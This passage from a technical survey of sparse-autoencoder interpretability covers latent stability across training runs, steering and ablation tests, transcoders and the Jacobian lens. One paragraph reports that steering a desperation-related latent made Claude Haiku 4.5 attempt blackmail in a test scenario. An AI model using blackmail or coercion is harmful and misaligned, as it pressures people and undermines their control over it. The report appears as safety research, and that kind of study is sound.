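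When SAEs were trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, their latents still received high interpretability scores, but few of them reappeared in other training runs. Retraining can therefore detect a problem that automated descriptions miss.

### When two latents count as the same

All of these percentages depend on a rule for matching latents. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) compare three kinds of similarity between latents: in decoder direction, in the tokens on which they are active, and in how removing them changes the model's output. They prove that two latents can have identical directions and never be active together, or have perpendicular directions and always be active together, even when both SAEs reconstruct every activation exactly.

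For latents j and k with values hⱼ and hₖ, the similarity of their activity is

ρ = E[hⱼhₖ] / √(E[hⱼ²] E[hₖ²])

where E is the average over tokens. Suppose that one run has a single latent for a feature and another run splits it between two latents, which have the same direction but are active in different contexts. If each accounts for half of the original latent's squared activity, ρ is √(1/2) ≈ 0.71 for both, so each barely passes a threshold of 0.7. With three equal parts, ρ is 0.58 and none of them passes. Their decoder directions would all match perfectly, but a rule that pairs latents one to one can accept only one of the parts. Two dictionaries can thus contain the same information and still appear to disagree.

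Suvorikova and colleagues therefore allow a latent to be divided among several counterparts. They give each latent a weight proportional to its average squared value and use optimal transport, a method for moving one set of weights onto another over the shortest average distance. Latents that are active on the same tokens count as close together. In SAEs for a tiny model trained on children's stories, two latents from different runs both respond to "mom", "dad" and "my". The method assigned 98.75% of the first latent's weight to the second, but this made up only about 55% of the second latent's weight, so the second almost entirely covers the first and also does other things.

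The total cost measures how much two dictionaries differ, and it can be traced to particular latents. In GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and a larger model of children's stories, the strongest latents, with about half the total weight, accounted for 16–29% of the cost. The weakest, with only about a tenth of the weight, accounted for 28–40%. This fits Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that latents with little effect are the least likely to reappear after retraining. The cost also depends on the text used to measure it. For the tiny model, the same SAEs had a 2.6% higher cost on stories about families than on stories about animals.

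### The dispute over archetypal SAEs

*Archetypal SAE* (2025) tries to make SAEs more consistent between training runs by restricting each decoder direction to a weighted average of real activations, on the theory that directions tied to the data will vary less. In practice, the method averages the centers of clusters found by the k-means algorithm instead of the full set of activations. The resulting dictionaries were more similar across runs than those of ordinary SAEs.

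Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, attribute this to initialization. Archetypal SAEs start every run with the same cluster centers as their decoder directions, while ordinary SAEs start each run with different random directions. To separate the effect of the shared start from that of the archetypal design, Brzozowski and Chung gave an ordinary TopK SAE the same shared start. The table shows the results for layer 6 of Pythia-160M. The distance between runs is zero if the dictionaries are identical.

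| SAE | Starting directions | Distance between runs | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | Random | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal | Shared cluster centers | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| Ordinary TopK | Shared cluster centers | 0.112 | 0.914 |

With the shared start, an ordinary SAE was more consistent than the archetypal one, and the same was true in a vision model. Brzozowski and Chung also tested archetypal SAEs with random starts. After 50 million tokens, the distance between two runs had fallen from about 0.88 to 0.35, compared with 0.17 for ordinary SAEs. The archetypal restriction therefore seems to slow agreement between runs rather than cause it.

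Their second objection concerns the measure. Language model activations usually share a large average component. Unless researchers subtract it, the cluster centers point in somewhat similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.36 in Pythia. After subtraction, the average similarity is close to zero. Directions that stay near the centers can therefore look similar across runs even when they represent different things.

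Brzozowski and Chung used one layer of one language model and images of rabbits for the vision model, and did not search for the best training settings. Archetypal SAEs may do better elsewhere, and directions made from real data may be useful for other reasons. But Brzozowski and Chung's experiments undermine the evidence for the original claim, because two runs that never differed much cannot show that training makes different dictionaries converge. The same concern applies to comparisons between layers in Gemma Scope, whose developers told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the collection started from the same random seed.

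The choice of what to vary may explain other conflicting results. Paulo and Belrose found ReLU SAEs more consistent than TopK SAEs, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. Brzozowski and Chung report that Song and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in the settings they chose. Different numbers of dead latents may be part of the reason for the disagreement.

### Real features that do not return, and wrong ones that do

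A latent that doesn't reappear when an SAE is retrained can still reflect something real. Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial activations from 80 features that pointed in unrelated directions and 20 that all lay in the same plane. SAEs found the 80 features in almost every run, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The SAEs found the plane but divided it differently in each run. In GPT-2, too, the unstable latents of one run lay largely in the same subspace as those of other runs. For such features, comparing subspaces is a fairer test than comparing single directions. Comparing subspaces would also suit circular features, like the one for weekdays, because an SAE can cover a circle equally well with latents in many different positions.

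Two runs can have low similarity even when they have learned some of the same things. If two soft-frozen latents start from perpendicular random directions and both move as far as they can toward the same feature, their similarity is only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. They would count as unrelated under the usual threshold of 0.7.

A latent can also appear in every run and still be wrong. The simplest example is giving every run the same frozen random decoder, which produces perfect agreement even though no directions were learned. Initializing the runs independently rules this out, but they may still make the same mistakes if the training loss rewards them. For example, the loss rewards latents that mix features when L0 is too low. ReLU SAEs had the most consistent latents in GPT-2, even though their L1 penalty favors absorption and combined latents.

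Activations sometimes lack the information needed to correct a dictionary's mistakes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that training on reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate two features that always occur together. Every training run could then learn one latent for both, even if the model's later layers used them separately.

This affects attempts to build better dictionaries from latents that reappear across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues collected latents from several runs, kept the ones most likely to reappear, and used them to start a new SAE. After brief training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE, and its latents were more consistent. Selecting latents this way removes those that arise by chance in a single run. It would also remove most latents for the 20 features in the plane, and it would keep any mixture that minimizing the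 loss produces in every run.

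## Testing whether the model computes with the latents

Retraining an SAE shows which latents are stable, but a stable latent can still describe a pattern that the model never uses. Critics of the method argue that no study of activations alone can rule this out, because different computations can operate on the same activations.

### Patterns that the model ignores

Suppose a model receives two numbers, x and y, and computes 2x + y. In all its data, the point (x, y) lies on a complicated curve, but the model has not learned this and treats the two numbers as independent. An SAE trained on the activations can still lower its loss by assigning latents to segments of the curve. A researcher could easily label these latents, because each is active in one recognizable situation. If the data cluster at a few points on the curve, retraining the SAE would even produce the same latents. Yet nothing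 in the model distinguishes one segment from another. If the data came from a different curve, a new SAE would learn different latents, even though the model's weights were the same.

A second example is a model that draws animals on request. Its first thirty layers interpret the request and summarize it in about fifty variables, such as furriness, size and tail length. The next thirty layers use only these variables to work out what shapes to draw. An SAE trained on the later layers would probably find latents for "giraffe" and "elephant", and a larger one might add "fat giraffe". But the later layers have no separate representation of a giraffe. Given suitable values for the fifty variables, they would draw a unicorn even if the training data contained none, and we could not predict this from a list of animal latents.

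Language models suit SAEs better than the drawing model does because they handle a huge number of tasks but only a few at a time, so even a variable that is always active within one task is rarely active overall. The dictionary also has to cover every task. With 1,000 tasks of 50 attributes and 1,000 items each, a dictionary of attributes needs 50,000 latents and a dictionary of items needs a million. An SAE with a limited number of latents may therefore learn the attributes, just as it may learn colors and shapes separately when there are many combinations. This makes the SAE more likely to learn the right dictionary, but it doesn't give researchers a way to check whether it has.

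### Whether all circuits share one set of directions

Both examples assume that the model has one correct set of variables at each layer. Different circuits may instead divide the same space in different ways. Suppose "size" has the direction (1, 0), "furriness" has (0, 1), and the model represents a bear as (0.8, 0.6). One circuit stores facts about bears and reads along the bear direction. Another predicts allergies and reads only furriness. In a dictionary of animals, the bear circuit has one connection, but the allergy circuit has a connection to every furry animal. In a dictionary of attributes, the allergy circuit has one connection, but the bear circuit needs connections to both size and furriness.

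Putting all three directions in the dictionary doesn't solve the problem. The activation equals one unit of "bear", and it also equals 0.8 of "size" plus 0.6 of "furriness". Including both in full would give twice the activation, so each can supply only half. The bear latent then has a value of 0.5, and the bear circuit appears to get half its input from "bear" and half from the two attributes. No dictionary gives all three features their correct values, even though each is a single direction that a circuit can read linearly.

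One could object that the attributes are the real units, because the bear in this example is nothing more than its attributes. The model could not distinguish a bear with exactly a rabbit's attributes from a rabbit. But a circuit that responds specifically to bears is part of how the model works, and it would be hard to recognize in a diagram that shows only attributes. A space of fifty attributes also has room for many directions like the one for bears, because random directions in fifty dimensions typically have cosine similarities of only about ±0.14. How often language models are organized like this is an open question.

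### What interventions can settle

Interventions can distinguish some of these possibilities. In the first example, a researcher can change x while holding y fixed, which moves the activation off the curve. If the output always changes by 2 for each unit of x, the segments play no role in the computation. In the drawing model, a researcher can increase furriness alone. If the model then drew a furry giraffe, that would be evidence that the later layers use furriness separately.

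To run these tests, researchers need a candidate variable to change. The tests also produce activations that don't occur naturally, and the model may respond to them in unusual ways. Researchers who rely on these tests accept part of the criticism, since they need information about the model's computation to decide which features of the activations matter. Defenders of SAEs can accept this and still regard a dictionary as a good source of candidate variables.

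Another defense of the latents is that a readable translation of the activations is enough, even if the model doesn't compute with them. This is true for a monitor that detects a familiar concept, such as giraffes. But the translation fails to predict what the model will do in new situations that involve a concept missing from the dictionary, such as unicorns when the dictionary covers only familiar animals.

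### Why successful steering leaves the direction uncertain

Most interventions on latents are simpler than these and only add or remove a single direction. Suppose that the model uses a direction v, while the latent's direction is

d = 0.8v + 0.6u

where u is perpendicular to v and has little effect on the output. Adding 10v and adding 12.5d both move the activation by 10 along v. Researchers usually try several strengths and keep one that works, so steering can succeed equally well with v, d and many other directions at the same angle to v. The negation experiments are a real example, since in Gemma and Qwen a single latent's direction worked about as well as the average difference between negated and ordinary sentences.

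Ablation distinguishes right from wrong directions somewhat better because a higher strength cannot make up for a wrong direction. If the activation is v, removing its component along d leaves 0.36v − 0.48u, which still contains more than a third of the original feature. But the model may have other routes to the same output, as it did for in-context tasks.

A feature may not have a single correct direction, because the best direction for reading it can differ from the best one for changing it. Suppose "French" has the direction (1, 0) and "legal" has (0.6, 0.8). A circuit that measures "French" without interference from "legal" has to read along (1, −0.75), which gives 1 for French and 0 for legal. Adding (1, 0) to an activation raises "French" by 1 and leaves "legal" unchanged, but adding the reading direction raises "French" by 1.56 and lowers "legal" by 0.94. This may help explain why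 linear probes in AxBench detected concepts well but steered poorly. An SAE has separate encoder and decoder directions for this reason, but its training does not ensure that either matches the directions the model's circuits use.

### Downstream connections

A latent affects the output through the later parts of the model that read it, so its connections to them should be a better guide to its function than the texts that activate it. In a May 2026 update, Anthropic describes two latents from a cross-layer transcoder (a relative of the SAE, described below) that were both active on the word "green" when a model had to name the color of grass. The two had similar activating texts and directly promoted similar words. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the other had no effect.

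The researchers then ranked each latent's connections to later latents, using the model's weights and how often the latents were active together. The ineffective latent was connected mainly to latents for hexadecimal color codes, and the effective one to latents for naming colors, including one that promotes the word "green". From this, the researchers correctly predicted that the ineffective latent would affect answers about hex codes. When the prompt asked for the hex value of green, suppressing that latent changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

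To test the idea more widely, the team collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents. In each group, only one latent changed the answer to a given prompt when suppressed. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the latents in each group using different information. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right latent first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each latent | Average score |
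|---|---|
| Activating texts | 0.457 |
| Activating texts and promoted words | 0.446 |
| Activating texts and downstream connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Judging from activating texts alone was barely better than chance for identifying the latent that mattered. The groups were chosen so that their latents looked alike, which makes this test harder than usual, but it is relevant to audits because they often turn up many latents with similar labels. The connections helped only modestly. In a group of four, a score of 0.355 corresponds to an average position of about 2.1, compared with 2.5 for guessing.

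In a safety example from the same update, several latents seemed related to desperation, but only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it. Adding that latent's direction made Claude Haiku 4.5 attempt blackmail in a test scenario where it normally refuses. Adding the directions of the other candidates did not have this effect. Anthropic presents all of these results as preliminary.

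### Latents that predict errors and latents that cause them

*From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues, October 2026) tested more systematically whether latents that predict a behavior also cause it. The audit covered wrong answers by Gemma 3 1B and 4B on eight multiple-choice datasets. It used the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs to record latents on about 1.5 million prompts, which included each question in several formats and with its options in different orders. Classifiers that used up to 1,000 latents at the end of the prompt distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.715.

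Many latents could have predicted errors for uninteresting reasons, such as responding to questions whose correct answer is A. The researchers therefore measured how strongly each latent depended on the letter of the correct answer, the prompt format, the order of the options and text properties such as topic. They excluded any latent in roughly the top fifth on any of these measures. This and several other filters reduced the candidates from 81,304 to 2,205. From the best 300, they chose the 55 whose directions were most clearly connected to the scores for the right or wrong answer.

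They then changed one latent at a time on prompts where it was active, setting it to zero or its average, or raising it by one, two or four standard deviations. They made each change throughout the question or the answer options, and the table compares the chosen latents with random active ones. The margin is the score for the right answer minus the highest score for a wrong one.

| Result | Chosen latents | Random latents |
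|---|---|---|
| Average size of the change in margin | 0.187 | 0.146 |
| Wrong answers that became right | 0.189% | 0.058% |
| Number of answers corrected | 35 | 8 |
| Number of right answers lost | 36 | 13 |
| Number of interventions | 41,280 | 28,545 |

The chosen latents had more influence than random ones, but they made as many answers wrong as they corrected. The direction of their effects also varied with the prompt format and the order of the options. At the last token of the prompt, they changed the margin less than random latents did (0.154 against 0.237).

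For comparison, Nourbakhsh and colleagues chose latents for prediction alone, using an adapted version of HalluSAE, a method for detecting false statements with SAE latents. These latents predicted errors well and changed the margin by an average of 1.76 at the last token, but they did not correct significantly more answers. Of the 711 latents the method used, 95.5% failed the filter for uninteresting causes in every setting where it selected them. The tested latents were typically active on 58% of prompts, compared with about 0.13% for the other groups, so the method seems to have selected mainly dense latents.

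The audit shows that a latent's success at predicting a behavior is poor evidence that it causes the behavior. The latents could still be valid units of analysis. A latent that accurately represents uncertainty would predict errors, but changing it would not supply the missing knowledge. An error may also depend on many latents, and the experiment changed only one.

### Circuits of latents across examples and tasks

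A test can cover a whole circuit instead of one latent at a time. Li and Subramani asked whether a circuit contains the same parts from one example of a task to the next, and whether removing it hurts performance on that task more than on others. They used six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, with 1,000 examples of each. For every example, they estimated each model part's effect and kept the top 10%. They defined a task's circuit as the parts kept in at least half of its examples.

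Consistency is the average share of an example's important parts that belong to the task's circuit. The specificity gap is the loss of accuracy from removing a task's own circuit, minus the average loss from removing other tasks' circuits. The table gives results for Gemma-2-2B with Gemma Scope SAEs of about 16,000 latents per layer. Gaps are percentages of the model's original accuracy.

| Parts | Consistency | Specificity gap |
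|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | 91–100%, depending on the task | −0.2% |
| Neurons | 9.4% | 29.7% |
| SAE latents | 17.3% | 28.3% |

By these measures, latents resemble neurons. Circuits of latents were about as specific as circuits of neurons and only slightly more consistent. Most of the difference in consistency came from addition, where it was 41% for latents and 4% for neurons. The latent circuits were much smaller, though, averaging 226 latents compared with 2,242 neurons, and had similar effects on accuracy. Larger dictionaries, with about 65,000 latents per layer, did not improve consistency on the three tasks where the researchers tried them.

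Low consistency has a benign explanation in some tasks. In one task, the model must complete a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. Removing the 256 latents in the circuit shared across examples left accuracy at 100%, but removing the latents most important to each example made the correct name far less likely. The shared latents apparently represent the sentence template, while the latents that select the name differ between examples. This would be expected if the model represents each name separately, but it means the shared circuit does not explain how the model chooses a name.

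The removals also leave in place the reconstruction error, which contained 6% to 53% of the activation variance on these prompts, depending on the layer. The model could therefore still use a large part of some activations after a whole circuit of latents was removed.

### Training on the model's computation

The experiments so far test latents after training. Other methods include information about the model's computation in the training itself. They differ in what they try to preserve:

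| Method | What training preserves | Example it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end SAE | The model's predictions | The curve that the model ignores |
| Transcoder | The output of an MLP, given its input | The square that ten neurons compute together |
| Crosscoder | Activations at several layers, using shared latents | A feature that spans layers |
| Parameter decomposition | The model's weights and outputs | Circuits that read different directions |

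An end-to-end SAE has the same structure as an ordinary one but a different loss:

L = KL(p ‖ p̂) + λS(f(x))

Here p is the model's original distribution over next tokens, p̂ is the distribution when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and KL measures the difference between them. In the model that computes 2x + y, the SAE only has to preserve that sum. Representing the curve doesn't help, so one latent along (2, 1) and an opposite one for negative values are enough.

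But this loss still favors combined latents such as "French legal text", because they give the later layers the same activation with a smaller sparsity penalty. The SAE can also preserve the output while changing the computation that produces it. The loss treats any two activations with the same value of 2x + y as interchangeable, even if an intermediate layer would normally process them differently, so some versions also penalize differences in later activations.

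A transcoder learns to imitate an MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. It receives the MLP's input x and has to predict its output:

L = ‖MLP(x) − T(x)‖² + λS(f(x))

where T(x) is the transcoder's prediction. This helps when many neurons jointly compute one quantity, such as x², because the transcoder has to reproduce only the result and not the values of the individual neurons. A cross-layer transcoder, like the one in Anthropic's experiment with "green", lets each latent contribute to the outputs of several later MLPs.

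A crosscoder reads activations from several layers and reconstructs all of them from one set of latents. Each latent has a separate decoder direction for every layer, so a feature that persists through ten layers can have one latent instead of ten.

Transcoders and crosscoders don't fully solve the problem of the ignored curve. If an MLP only rotates the plane in which the curve lies, its output contains a rotated copy of the curve. A transcoder can predict this output with one latent per segment, and a crosscoder can use the same latents to reconstruct both the original curve and the rotated copy. Combinations such as "blue square" can persist from layer to layer in the same way.

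Parameter decomposition starts from the weights instead of the activations. It writes the model's weights W as a sum of components,

W = P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + …

and asks that each component be simple and that few components be needed to reproduce the output on any one input. In the example with the bear, the circuit for facts about bears and the circuit for allergies could become separate components. Each would read its own direction, and the directions would not have to form a single dictionary. The curve would also be less of a problem, because it is a property of the data and not of the weights.

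The method still has to estimate which components each input needs and assume that the right decomposition uses few of them at a time. An early version proved very sensitive to its training settings. The components must add up to the original weights, a constraint that SAEs lack, but this does not by itself determine how to divide the weights.

### Directions defined by their effect on later words

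The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in July 2026, derives its directions from the model's later output without training a dictionary. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measure how a small change to the activation at one layer changes the activations at the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones. They average this effect over 1,000 prompts:

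J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Here h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and token t, and the average includes every later token t′ as well as t itself. Multiplying J_ℓ by W_U, the matrix that turns final activations into scores for words, gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. To read an activation h_ℓ, the researchers compute

softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

and list the highest-ranked tokens, which are the words that the activation makes more likely, either now or later in the text.

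This method would find the direction (2, 1) in the model that computes 2x + y, whatever curve the data lie on. But in a real model, the effect of a change depends on the context, so the average still depends on which prompts are chosen.

The result resembles an SAE's dictionary in form. Gurnee and colleagues describe an activation as a sum of a few of these directions with nonnegative coefficients, plus a remainder. They call the set of all such sums the J-space. In the layers where the method works best, about 25 directions are typically active at once, and they account for at most 10% of the variance in activations, after subtracting what random directions would explain. The lens is not meant to reconstruct everything, though an SAE that left out this much would be poor by the usual standards.

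This small part of the activation has a large effect, for its size, on what a model reports. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. The researchers split the average activation for each concept into its J-space part, which held only 6–7% of the variance, and the rest. They then used each part, rescaled to the same size, to try to replace the model's choice with a different item. The new item became one of the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials with the J-space part and 5% with the rest.

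The lens selects directions for their effect on words, so some advantage in changing words is guaranteed. The effects on reasoning are more informative. Removing the ten most active directions at each token across a wide range of layers reduced Sonnet's accuracy on questions that require two steps of recall almost to zero, but hardly changed its performance on tasks such as judging the sentiment of a text. The J-space therefore seems to carry intermediate results that the model needs for some kinds of reasoning, while much other processing does not depend on the J-space.

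Gurnee and colleagues also compared these directions with SAE latents. Only a small fraction of latents had decoder directions aligned with the J-space, and many of the others concerned syntax and other low-level information. The MLP in the following layer amplified J-space directions up to about ten times as much as random ones. In some layers, it amplified the SAE latents most aligned with the J-space even more. The researchers suggest that these latents may be closer to the model's own directions than the lens directions are, because the lens can only represent concepts with single-token names. Researchers can therefore use amplification to select latents for further testing, although strong amplification does not show what a latent means.

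An outside review that Anthropic invited found the evidence for such intermediate results strong, especially the experiments that replaced an unstated middle step, such as "France" in a question about the capital of the country that makes champagne. In the relevant layers, replacing the middle step changed the answer more often than replacing the answer did. According to the review, the lens is a useful approximation that will miss some concepts and report others wrongly, so it is better for suggesting explanations than for confirming them. The reviewer's team also reproduced several of the results on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, using only 25 prompts to calculate the average.

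In a small independent test on GPT-2, the simpler logit lens recovered the model's next token better than the Jacobian lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. It was also better at predicting tokens up to five places ahead, which is closer to the Jacobian lens's intended use. More data and different settings did not reverse the result.

Predicting the next token is not a direct test of whether the lens finds intermediate results. In Sonnet 4.5, too, the lens rarely matches the next token until the last few layers. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, and small models like it may have few intermediate results to find. Still, the test is a reason not to assume the lens works in every model. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether small models have a similar J-space.

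### Descriptions in place of directions

A list of active directions, whether from an SAE or the Jacobian lens, may not show which color goes with which shape. Natural language autoencoders avoid fixed directions altogether by describing each activation in ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation h into a description z, and the second turns z back into an activation. Training reduces the average reconstruction error,

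‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR is the second copy. The first copy learns by reinforcement learning, with more reward for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions. Both copies start by learning from summaries of the text that produced each activation. At that stage, the reconstructions explain about 30–40% of the variance, and further training raises this to 60–80%.

A description can express relations that a sum of latents cannot, and nobody has to label it afterwards. But the loss does not require the text to be true, or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues keep it readable by starting from summaries and penalizing large departures from the model's normal way of writing. The descriptions still contain false details. For a text about a historical dynasty, a description may name a king the text never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and claims that recur in the descriptions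 of neighboring tokens are more likely to be true.

The researchers also tested whether the descriptions identify something the model uses. A description of Claude Opus 4.6's activation at the end of a couplet's first line suggested that the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the description's references to rabbits and carrots with mice and cheese, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time, though some of the lines were odd.

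The intervention was necessary because the training objective still concerns the activations. For the model that computes 2x + y, specifying where the point lies on the curve would allow an excellent reconstruction without describing the sum.
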